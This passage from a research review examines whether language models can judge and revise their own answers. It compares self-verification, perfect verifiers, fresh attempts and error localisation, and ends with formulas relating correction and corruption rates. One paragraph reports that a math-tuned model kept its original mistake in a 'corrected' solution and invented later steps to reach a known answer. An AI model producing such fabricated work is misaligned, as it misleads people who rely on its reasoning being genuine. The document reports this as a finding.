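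With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, backward verification raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. The 60.8% baseline used a single solution per problem, so part of the gain may come from having five candidates to choose from. Majority voting alone reached 78.0%, and using backward verification to choose between the two most popular answers added only 0.3 points.

A better measure of judging is how often it picks the right answer when one is available. Weng and colleagues tested this on 601 GSM8K problems whose candidate answers included both right and wrong ones. Backward verification picked a right answer on 58.9% of these problems, compared with 35.7% for random choice. The model's most likely solution was right on 53.4%, so verification added 5.5 percentage points. With the weaker code-davinci-001, verification raised GSM8K accuracy only from 13.8% to 13.9%, perhaps because recovering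 a hidden number is itself a math problem.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain from its own judgements. For each problem, the model samples many solutions and scores them, and a filter favours those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average accuracy:

gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering

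The relative gap is the gap divided by the share of solutions that were wrong before filtering, which is the most that filtering could add. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a problem are right, and the filter keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the solutions kept, 64% are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points and the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

This measure resembles the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues, with the model as its own judge. But the filtering happens within each problem, so a problem that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing. The measure also differs from Hard2Verify's comparison of two accuracies, because a judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero, however high its accuracy.

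Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute and also depended on the task. On four-by-four Sudoku, only the largest models gained from filtering. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters by 16.99 points, from 8.82%. Checking a Sudoku grid takes only a few comparisons, so the results for smaller models suggest that even a simple check is of little use to a model that can't carry it out accurately.

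On trivia questions, the gap between judging an answer and producing one was close to zero. This seems to conflict with the finding that models recognise facts before they can recall them. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 was also better at recognising the final scores of basketball games from around 2013 than at recalling them. It gave the right score for 50% of the games, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

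The two results are compatible because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores in that test, whereas the model produced the wrong answers itself in Song and colleagues' study. A model that generates a wrong score from memory is likely to accept the same score when it judges. The percentages also have different baselines, because random guessing gives the right verdict half the time but almost never the right score.

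### Verifiable tasks in a full correction loop

If easy checks make verdicts more reliable, correction should work best on tasks that have them. Stav and colleagues tested this on 234 satisfiability formulas, about 900 problems from the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 200 multiple-choice questions from the expert-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. The table compares satisfiability with Humanity's Last Exam, using corruption rates calculated from the counts they report.

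| Model | Satisfiability: accuracy before → after | Corruption rate | Exam: accuracy before → after | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
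| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

The Gemini Pro row uses version 3 for satisfiability and version 2.5 for the exam. On satisfiability, the models kept nearly all of their right answers, as they would if they had checked each clause accurately. On the exam, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers. They had started with only 19 to 33 right answers each, and their initial accuracy was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so even random changes could have raised their scores.

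The satisfiability gains are harder to attribute. Stav and colleagues did not collect separate verdicts or compare revisions with fresh attempts. Only the correction prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to verify answers to 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have a larger average gain from correction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). The correlation with gain was 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a task needs. Film recommendations, which scored low on both ratings, got worse with correction. For individual models, the correlation between verifiability and gain ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

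Some tasks don't fit the pattern. Bracket matching had the highest verifiability score but improved by only 3.1 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, where a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. These puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability but 97 for reasoning. Checking an answer against the clues can require reconstructing most of the arrangement, so the gain may come from solving the puzzle a second time rather than from judging the first answer.

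## What revision achieves when the error is reported correctly

The improvement on zebra puzzles, like that from any correction loop, could have come from a second chance at the problem rather than from revision. Two changes to the experiment address this. A perfect verifier replaces the model's own verdicts, so that only wrong solutions are revised. A comparison run uses the same verifier and number of tries, but starts over each time instead of revising.

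The comparison run matters because a perfect verifier makes almost any procedure look good. It never discards a right solution, so accuracy can't fall. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, ten independent fresh attempts will include at least one right solution 89% of the time, and the verifier will pick it out. Revision has to beat the share of problems solved within *k* such attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ over all problems, where *q* is the model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. Huang and colleagues pointed out that loops that used the answer key to decide when to stop had the same advantage.

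### GPT-4 with its own verdicts and with perfect ones

Stechly and colleagues made both changes in 2024 with GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. They used 100 problems in each of four domains: graph colouring, Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it finds a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

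The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and each prompt contained every earlier solution with the feedback on it. In one version, GPT-4 judged and critiqued its own solutions in separate calls. In the other, a program checked the solutions and reported only whether they were correct, the first error, or all errors. For the fresh attempts, the team repeated the original prompt until the program accepted a solution or the attempts ran out. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

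| Domain | First answer | Loop, own verdicts | Loop, perfect bare verdicts | Loop, first error named | Loop, all errors named | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

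On graph colouring, the loop cut GPT-4's accuracy from 16% to 2% when it relied on the model's own verdicts. With verdicts that were always correct but gave no details of the errors, accuracy rose to 38%, but 15 fresh attempts did about as well, at 40%. If GPT-4's chance of success had been 16% on every graph, 15 fresh attempts would have solved 93% of them, so it evidently had a good chance on some graphs and almost none on others.

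False rejections explain much of the collapse. When tested as a verifier, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings (95.8%) and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans (97.1%). The rates were far lower in Game of 24 (20.7%) and Blocksworld (15.5%). In colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the loop discarded nearly every correct solution and continued until it reached the limit.

But false rejections alone would not reduce accuracy to 2%. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of valid colourings and 6.5% of invalid ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling which were right. If its revisions had been as good as its first answers, the loop would have returned a valid colouring about 16% of the time, whichever round it stopped in. The revisions must have been considerably worse. Each prompt contained a growing number of failed colourings and critiques, and many of the critiques cited edges that did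 not exist.

Extra attempts helped little without a reliable verifier. Majority voting over 15 samples solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems, 14% of the colourings, 42% of the Blocksworld problems and 4% of the disguised ones, almost the same as with a single answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

### The Blocksworld exception

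Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well. It is the only domain where GPT-4's own verdicts raised its accuracy, from 40% to 55%, and the only one where the content of the feedback clearly mattered. Naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. That difference is too large to be chance with 100 problems, and 87% is well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts.

An earlier study by the same group, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Accuracy on Blocksworld also started at 40%, and it rose to 55% with GPT-4's own verdicts and 88% with a perfect verifier that named errors. On a smaller set of 50 problems, accuracy was 74% with bare verdicts and 86% when errors were named. That difference is only six problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that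 detailed feedback had little effect.

In the earlier run, GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the loop returned (84%). A loop stops when the judge accepts a plan, so the invalid plans it returns are mostly ones that the judge has accepted. The 84% therefore describes the reliability of the loop's output. In the later test, GPT-4 accepted only 18.6% of invalid plans, which is a better guide to how it judges an invalid plan in general.

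Blocksworld feedback is unusually easy to act on. It identifies the first move that can't be carried out and the reason, such as another block being on top of the one to be moved. The model can keep the earlier moves and insert whatever is missing. In graph colouring, by contrast, recolouring one point to remove a clash may create another elsewhere.

The disguised version of Blocksworld shows that a precise error message is useful only if the model can work out how to act on it. The disguised version has the same logical structure and the same kinds of error message as the ordinary one, but more detailed messages did not help. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems when told only whether its plan was correct, 8% when told the first error and 6% when told all the errors.

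### When the model learns only that it is wrong

When a question has a few fixed options, telling a model only that its answer is wrong should help, because that eliminates one of them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this on 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. They told each model truthfully whether its first answer was correct and let it answer again. A model that dropped its rejected answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time.

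DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, about the rate expected from picking one of the other options at random. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, half the guessing rate. They may have repeated the rejected answer or switched to another wrong option to which they assigned nearly as much probability. All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers when told that these were correct. The study dates from 2026, but the models were released in 2024 or early 2025.

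Small models struggle even more when there are no answer options to choose from. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, used an answer key to send only wrong solutions to revision. When prompted to revise, LLaMA-2-13B fixed 4.0% of its wrong solutions on GSM8K, and Gemma-7B fixed 2.1%. After each model was trained on critiques it had written while shown the correct solution, the rates rose to 14.0% and 17.4%. Inaccurate verdicts were therefore not the only obstacle to self-correction for these models.

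Zhang and colleagues then paired the same trained reviser with different judges. LLaMA's first answers to GSM8K were wrong on 62.8% of the problems. With perfect verdicts, it revised all of those and gained 8.8 percentage points. With a judge trained from the same model, it revised only 19.0% of its answers, and 10.8% of those revisions were right, so the gain was at most about two points. With GPT-4 as the judge, it revised 63.3% of its answers, close to the share that were wrong, and 15.6% of those revisions were right. That rate is higher than with perfect verdicts, probably because some of the answers GPT-4 flagged were already right and stayed right.

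The study doesn't include fresh attempts on the same problems, so the models might have reached some of the corrected answers without seeing the old solution. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing among the other four would fix 25% of wrong answers. The trained models fixed 54.3% and 55.6%, while untrained Gemma fixed 22.4%, no better than guessing.

### Restarting from the faulty step

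A system that knows where the error is can keep the steps before it, which could help a lot in a long solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds 35% of the time. If the first seven steps of an old attempt are right and the model restarts from there, it needs only three more correct steps and succeeds 73% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a step the model has already got wrong is likely to be harder than average.

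Tyen and colleagues separately tested error location and error correction on 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks, including sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and multi-step arithmetic. Human annotators marked the first mistake in the chains from four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. Five models then had to identify the first mistake or report that there was none.

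GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall when it judged each step in a separate call. GPT-3.5 Turbo never got above 15%, and PaLM 2 reached about 25% on its own chains. Asking for a reasoned check of every step produced more false alarms on chains without a mistake, since each extra check is another opportunity to report one.

For the correction experiment, a program went back to the marked mistake and had PaLM 2 regenerate that step at temperature 1. If the new step was identical to the old one, the program used another of up to eight samples. PaLM 2 then completed the solution at temperature 0. As a control, the team restarted other runs from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

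| Task | Restart from the true mistake | Restart from a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Revision worked much better on every task when the model was given the error's true location rather than a random one. Revision also made some right answers wrong, because a chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still end correctly, but these losses were mostly smaller with the true location.

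Tyen and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can correct their errors when given the location. However, PaLM 2 received only the original prompt and the steps before the mistake, with no indication that a mistake had occurred. The program cut the text at the mistake and rejected any new step identical to the original one. "Correction" here means a fresh attempt from the last good step. The experiment shows that a correct beginning helps, but it doesn't test whether a model can read a faulty solution and repair it.

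The experiment also lacks a comparison with solving each problem again from the start. Restarting from a random step is a weaker control because that step often comes after the mistake, which leaves the error in place. When Tyen and colleagues simulated error reports that were sometimes wrong, gains from revision outweighed losses on most tasks once the reported location was right about 60–70% of the time. Even GPT-4 located errors correctly less often than that on average.

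### Why locations are hard to obtain

Knowing the right answer doesn't make the first error easy to find. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions to 1,002 grade-school problems and 2,077 harder ones. Each model had to name the first wrong step with no help, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the faulty solution that it had written using the reference.

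| Model | Easier problems: no help → reference → corrected version | Harder problems: no help → reference → corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 63.6% → 64.6% | 39.3% → 43.7% → 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% → 62.4% → 64.8% | 24.1% → 39.5% → 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% → 64.1% → 63.7% | 42.5% → 49.7% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% → 30.4% → 19.1% | 21.9% → 28.5% → 21.5% |

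Even with a reference solution, the best model missed more than a third of the errors on the easier problems and half on the harder ones. A reference may solve the problem differently from the faulty solution, so the steps don't line up. A corrected version of the faulty solution keeps the same approach, which makes the first difference easier to see.

By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers had tuned to solve mathematics problems, often left the original mistake in its "corrected" version and then made up later steps to reach the known answer. Yet it could do the faulty step correctly when solving the problem on its own. Across all six models, solving a problem was only weakly related to locating the error in someone else's solution to it.

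Li had each model correct its own wrong solutions, both unaided and with a hint giving the step that the model itself had picked out as faulty. In Li's table of results, the hints lowered GPT-3.5's corrections from 45 to 26 out of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 43 to 19 out of 148, but DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. Li's conclusion that the hints hurt every model therefore doesn't match the table. DeepSeek's three extra corrections could easily be chance, so they don't show that hints help either.

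In Li's experiment, the models generated their own hints about where the error was, so many hints were probably wrong. A wrong hint can direct attention to a sound step and away from the real error. The results are therefore compatible with Tyen and colleagues' finding that correct error locations help.

Li also proposes that strong models correct a smaller share of their errors because those errors are "deeper", meaning that the model misread the problem or reasoned badly rather than making an arithmetic slip. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, fixed 16.7% of its errors unaided, a smaller share than the other two. But it made only 30 errors, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from 30 cases, although they would fit a sample of nine. A simpler explanation is that strong models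 fail on harder problems, where a second attempt is also likely to fail.

Letting the models verify and solve again for up to three rounds raised the share of errors fixed to 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Claude. Li reports the best result across the rounds and doesn't compare it with a matching number of fresh attempts, so the figures don't show how much the earlier solutions contributed. The test included only wrong solutions, so it couldn't show whether revision would make correct ones wrong.

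### Separate steps and self-made locations

Newer models can locate their own errors well enough to make restarting useful, at least when their solutions are clearly divided into steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thought-ICS, a method in which a model writes its solution one short step at a time. If the solution is judged incorrect, the model names the first faulty step, and a program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining steps.

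In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. In step 3, it set out to measure a connecting line against a perpendicular direction. There are infinitely many such directions in three dimensions, and it used an arbitrary one. It then identified step 4 as the error, so the first restart kept the bad plan and produced another wrong answer. In the next round, it identified step 3 as the error, used a different formula and got the correct distance, 7.

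Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. With perfect verdicts, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It corrected 34% more wrong solutions than a version in which the model had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. Part of that difference comes from the format. With numbered steps, 0.8% of the locations were unusable, compared with 26.9% in continuous text, often because the program could not find the quoted passage.

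Restarts from an error-free beginning succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept an error. This ratio probably overstates the benefit of locating the error correctly, because a problem on which the model can find its error is likely to be easier for it in other ways. The error-free restarts also include cases where the model went back further than it needed to. In the extreme case, it reports the first step as the error and starts the whole problem again.

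The study's only sampling baseline is majority voting over ten solutions, which has no access to the perfect verdicts. On AIME problems, Thought-ICS raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 32% to 59%, while voting reached 43%. Ten fresh attempts checked by the same perfect verifier might also have reached 59%. The multiple-choice results are even harder to interpret, because a program with access to perfect verdicts could solve any four-option question within four tries by testing each option in turn.

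The table compares the gains for five of the models when they had to produce their own verdicts. To do this, a model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answered them without seeing the solution, and then gave a verdict. The last column shows the gains when the reviser also received the text of the judgement and the explanation of the error. All gains are in percentage points, and those for perfect verdicts come from the reported accuracies.

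| Model | Perfect verdicts, no critique | Own verdicts, no critique | Own verdicts with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.5 | 12.0 | 22.2 |

The Llama and Qwen models lost almost all of their gain without the perfect verifier. The GPT-OSS models judged their answers more accurately, with GPT-OSS-120B flagging 85% of its wrong first answers and accepting 96% of its right ones. Including the critique with the verdict nearly doubled the GPT-OSS models' gains, and GPT-OSS-120B gained more from its own verdicts with critiques than from perfect verdicts without them.

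Much of the solving may have happened during judging, which would make that last result less surprising. The experimenters had switched off GPT-OSS's usual hidden reasoning when it wrote solutions, and its first solutions averaged only about 530 tokens. Judging took about another 10,000 tokens per problem. The reviser may then have taken results from the critique, as it may have taken the number 2220 in the digits problem.

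Keeping the beginning of the old solution made little difference for these two models. When they received a critique and wrote a completely new solution, their accuracy was one or two points lower, within the margin of error. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, however, each gained 3.7 points from restarting partway.

### What an error message adds

The experiments so far change several parts of the prompt at once. A revision prompt may contain a notice that an attempt failed, the failed attempt itself, and a description of the error, and any of these could help or hurt. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated their effects, using the proof assistant Lean as a perfect verifier. They took one failed proof for each problem in a set of hard competition problems and had a model make four new attempts at each problem under each condition. The table shows how many problems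 the model solved at least once.

| Added to the theorem and an instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Failure notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Failure notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failure notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failure notice, failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
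| Failure notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing a model its own failed proof cut its successes by more than half compared with fresh attempts. A failed proof of a different theorem did little harm, so the length of the prompt can't be the main reason. Copying is a more likely cause, since Qwen reproduced its failed proof in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%, although the prompt identified the proof as wrong.

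With the correct error message, Qwen recovered from 18 solved problems to 40, but with a similar message from another problem it reached only 27. The improvement therefore depended partly on what the message said about this particular proof. When Qwen was not shown the failed proof, however, a correct message helped no more than a wrong one.

Most of the recovery came from one kind of error. Fifty of Qwen's failed proofs used Lean 3 syntax, which the current version of Lean rejects. On those problems, the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs were in the current syntax, and error messages didn't help it recover at all.

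This fits the results from Blocksworld. A critique helps more than a bare verdict when the model can see the failed attempt and the critique identifies a specific fault that the model can fix, such as outdated syntax or a blocked move. A message that a proof strategy has failed at some point gives the model much less information about what to do next. The correct location of an error can help even without a critique, as in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, because the program uses it to remove the faulty text before the model continues.

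### When revision beats a fresh attempt

Even with the failed proof and error message, Qwen solved fewer problems by revising than by starting again (40 versus 45). The success rates per attempt were almost equal, but the successes from fresh attempts were spread over more problems.

Longer loops gave similar results. On a separate set of 11 problems for each model, Li and Li allowed up to 64 attempts, with recent failed proofs and their error messages in the prompt. Qwen solved the problems in 44.5% of these runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh attempts, but with so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover did clearly worse in the loop, at 24.5% compared with 75.3% for fresh attempts. When the prompt included only the error messages, Qwen did about as well as with fresh attempts.

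Revision also used more tokens. For Qwen, the average revision prompt contained about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh prompt. When both methods had a total budget of 200,000 tokens per run, revision did even worse relative to fresh attempts. It matched them only for Qwen, and only when input tokens were not counted.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short programs for 378 tasks and had up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, judged by the same tests in every condition.

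| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output plus written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. Its score rose by 12.2 points when it revised its programs using test output, but by 18.3 points when it was simply asked again for fresh attempts. Revision therefore looks successful only when compared with the first try alone. The test output listed a failing input with the expected and actual results, but it was not measurably better than a notice that the program was wrong.

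The models again often copied their earlier work, with between 33% and 68% of revisions nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Writing a diagnosis first reduced the copying somewhat, but at 7 billion parameters it used two and a half times as many output tokens as fresh attempts for a gain of 0.8 points, which could have been due to chance.

The harm from seeing a failed program was smaller for better models. Across six configurations from two model families, it fell from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at first to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. Some of the trend is arithmetic, because the conditions can differ only on tasks the model failed at first, and a better model has fewer of these. As a share of those tasks, the harm still declines,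 but less steeply, ranging from about 18% down to 6.5%. The decline may continue in larger models, which Verma did not test.

Both 2026 studies used models that answered without a long chain of thought, and neither included a frontier model, but their findings change how the GPT-4 results can be interpreted. Stechly and colleagues showed that fresh attempts could match revision in most domains. The newer controls suggest this is partly because the failed attempt itself can worsen the model's next answer, so even a useful error message may only offset that effect.

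Revision is therefore most likely to beat a fresh attempt when most of the old solution is sound, the error is known precisely and the model can fix it without repeating the rest of the mistake. The clearest example without special training is GPT-4 solving Blocksworld problems after being told its first error. When a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of success and a reliable verifier can check it, trying again usually works as well as revising and uses less compute.

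Training can shift this balance. *PAG* (2025) reports on a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to judge and revise its own solutions. On MATH 500, sampling eight solutions, revising each once and taking a majority vote beat voting over fresh solutions that used four times the computation. This setup is also closer to ordinary use, because voting needs no perfect verifier. But the comparison covers judging and revising together, so it does not measure how much of the advantage came from better revisions.

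## How errors in judging and revising combine into final accuracy

A correction loop can change the number of right answers in only two ways: it can fix wrong answers, and it can spoil right ones. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that end up right) and *g* the corruption rate (the share of right answers that end up wrong). Then

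change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)·*c* − *p*·*g*

This identity is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of problems, provided that the same rule grades the answers before and after the loop. Accuracy rises when

*c* > *g*·*p* / (1 − *p*)

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 3 when *p* is 0.75 and 19 when *p* is 0.95, so to raise accuracy, a loop needs a correction rate more than 3 times its corruption rate in the first case and more than 19 times in the second. If 95% of first answers are right, a loop that corrupts more than one in 19 of them (5.3%) loses accuracy even if it fixes every error. Reitich (2026) concludes in *Correction and Corruption* that changes in accuracy from different starting points cannot be compared directly without both rates.

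*BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward verification, was compared with two methods that verify answers with programs. All three started from the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers. *BiVerify* fixed 261 of the wrong answers (40.3%), while the other two fixed 61 and 79. Each method changed between 20 and 23 right answers to wrong ones, or about 4%, so *BiVerify*'s advantage came from fixing more errors. If the same rates applied to a model that started at 95% accuracy, even *BiVerify* would lower the model's accuracy by 1.8 points.

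### Splitting each rate by step

Both rates still mix judging with revising. They come apart if the loop revises only the answers that its judge rejects, as SETS does. A wrong answer then becomes right only if the judge rejects it and the revision repairs it, and a right answer becomes wrong only if the judge rejects it and the revision loses it. This gives

*c* = *s*·*r* and *g* = *f*·*d*

where *s* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, *f* is the share of right answers that it rejects, *r* is the chance that a rejected wrong answer ends up right, and *d* is the chance that a rejected right answer ends up wrong. In a loop with several rounds, *r* and *d* cover everything that happens after the first rejection. Substituting into the identity gives

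change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r* − *p*·*f*·*d*

The derivation here is original, but *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) already proved an equivalent formula for another kind of loop, in which a program compares a model's claims about chemicals with databases.

The formula *c* = *s*·*r* fails if the model also revises answers that the judge accepted. Under the formula, *c*, the share of errors corrected, can't exceed *s*, the share recognised, but in Li's experiment Claude 3 Haiku corrected far more errors than it recognised.

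Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 800 right. The judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones (*s* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1). Revision corrects 40% of the rejected wrong answers and makes half of the rejected right ones wrong (*r* = 0.4, *d* = 0.5).

| | Wrong first answers | Right first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Rejected by the judge | 120 | 80 |
| Changed by revision | 48 become right | 40 become wrong |

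The loop gains 48 right answers and loses 40, so accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points, from 80% to 80.8%. The next table shows what happens when one step is perfect and the other is unchanged. Perfect verdicts mean *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, and perfect revision means *r* = 1 and *d* = 0. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that starts at 95%.

| | Change from 80% (points) | Change from 95% (points) |
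|---|---|---|
| Original loop | +0.8 | −3.6 |
| Perfect verdicts only | +8 | +2 |
| Perfect revision only | +12 | +3 |
| Both perfect | +20 | +5 |

The 20 points can't be divided uniquely between judging and revising because the factors multiply, so perfecting either step adds more once the other is perfect. Starting from the original loop, perfecting the verdicts first adds 7.2 points and perfecting revision afterwards adds 12. In the opposite order, revision adds 11.2 points and the verdicts add 8.

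At 95%, the loop repairs about 12 answers per 1,000 and loses about 48. The judge is the one from the earlier example of precision. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives a rule for when such a judge is good enough. If a share *π* of the rejected answers is wrong, an average revision gains *π*·*r* right answers and loses (1 − *π*)·*d*, so revising pays only if

*π* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

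For this loop, the precision threshold is 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. When the model starts at 80% accuracy, the judge's precision is 60%, which is just enough. When the model starts at 95%, the judge's precision is 24%, which is too low.

### Which step limits the gain

The limiting step differs between systems. In the system Polat and colleagues tested, it was detection. When their program finds a false claim, it gives the model the correct value from the database, so the model repaired 80–97% of the errors caught. The program caught between 19% and 94% of errors, depending on the kind of claim. For molecular formulas, 22% of the initial claims were wrong, the program caught 82% of those, and the model repaired 97% of the ones caught. Combining these rates predicts that 4.5% of claims would still be wrong, and the measured figure was 4%.

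Catching more errors did not always help. For formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability, adding a second detector that flagged a value if the model's repeated answers disagreed raised detection from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector also flagged 94% of the correct values from one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, and could not supply a reference value. Only 46% of the flagged values were correct after the model regenerated them.

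Hegde found that the repair step limited LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, on GSM8K. A classifier that examined the equations in each solution flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of the flagged answers were wrong. But a retry repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers. With the same number of retries, even a perfect detector would have gained an estimated 66 right answers, or five percentage points. In two thirds of the wrong solutions, every equation was true, and often the model had followed a mistaken plan. A judge has few clues that such a solution is wrong, and a reviser can keep little of it.

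*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports counts for all four step rates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 of 100 olympiad problems correctly. Gemini itself and the open model gpt-oss-20b then judged the same solutions, and Gemini revised the ones they rejected.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejected wrong answers repaired | Rejected right answers lost | Final accuracy |
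|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 of 27 | 0 of 1 | 64% |

Gemini caught more of its own errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. It also rejected 18 of its right answers, a third of the total. This did little damage only because revision left 15 of them unchanged. The other three became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

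These counts also show a weakness in calculations like the one for perfect verdicts, which assume that changing the judge leaves *r* and *d* unchanged. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the same reviser repaired 44% of the rejected wrong answers, compared with 22% when it was also the judge. The two judges rejected different answers and wrote different critiques, and either difference could have affected the repair rate. With so few cases, part of the gap may also be due to chance.

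Moderate rates of detecting and repairing errors can produce a large gain in accuracy when most first attempts are wrong. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that solve tasks by typing commands on a computer and can test their own work. On average, the agents detected 61% of their incorrect solutions, accepted 90% of their correct ones and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. These rates are close to those in the worked example, but accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points from the first complete solution to the final one.

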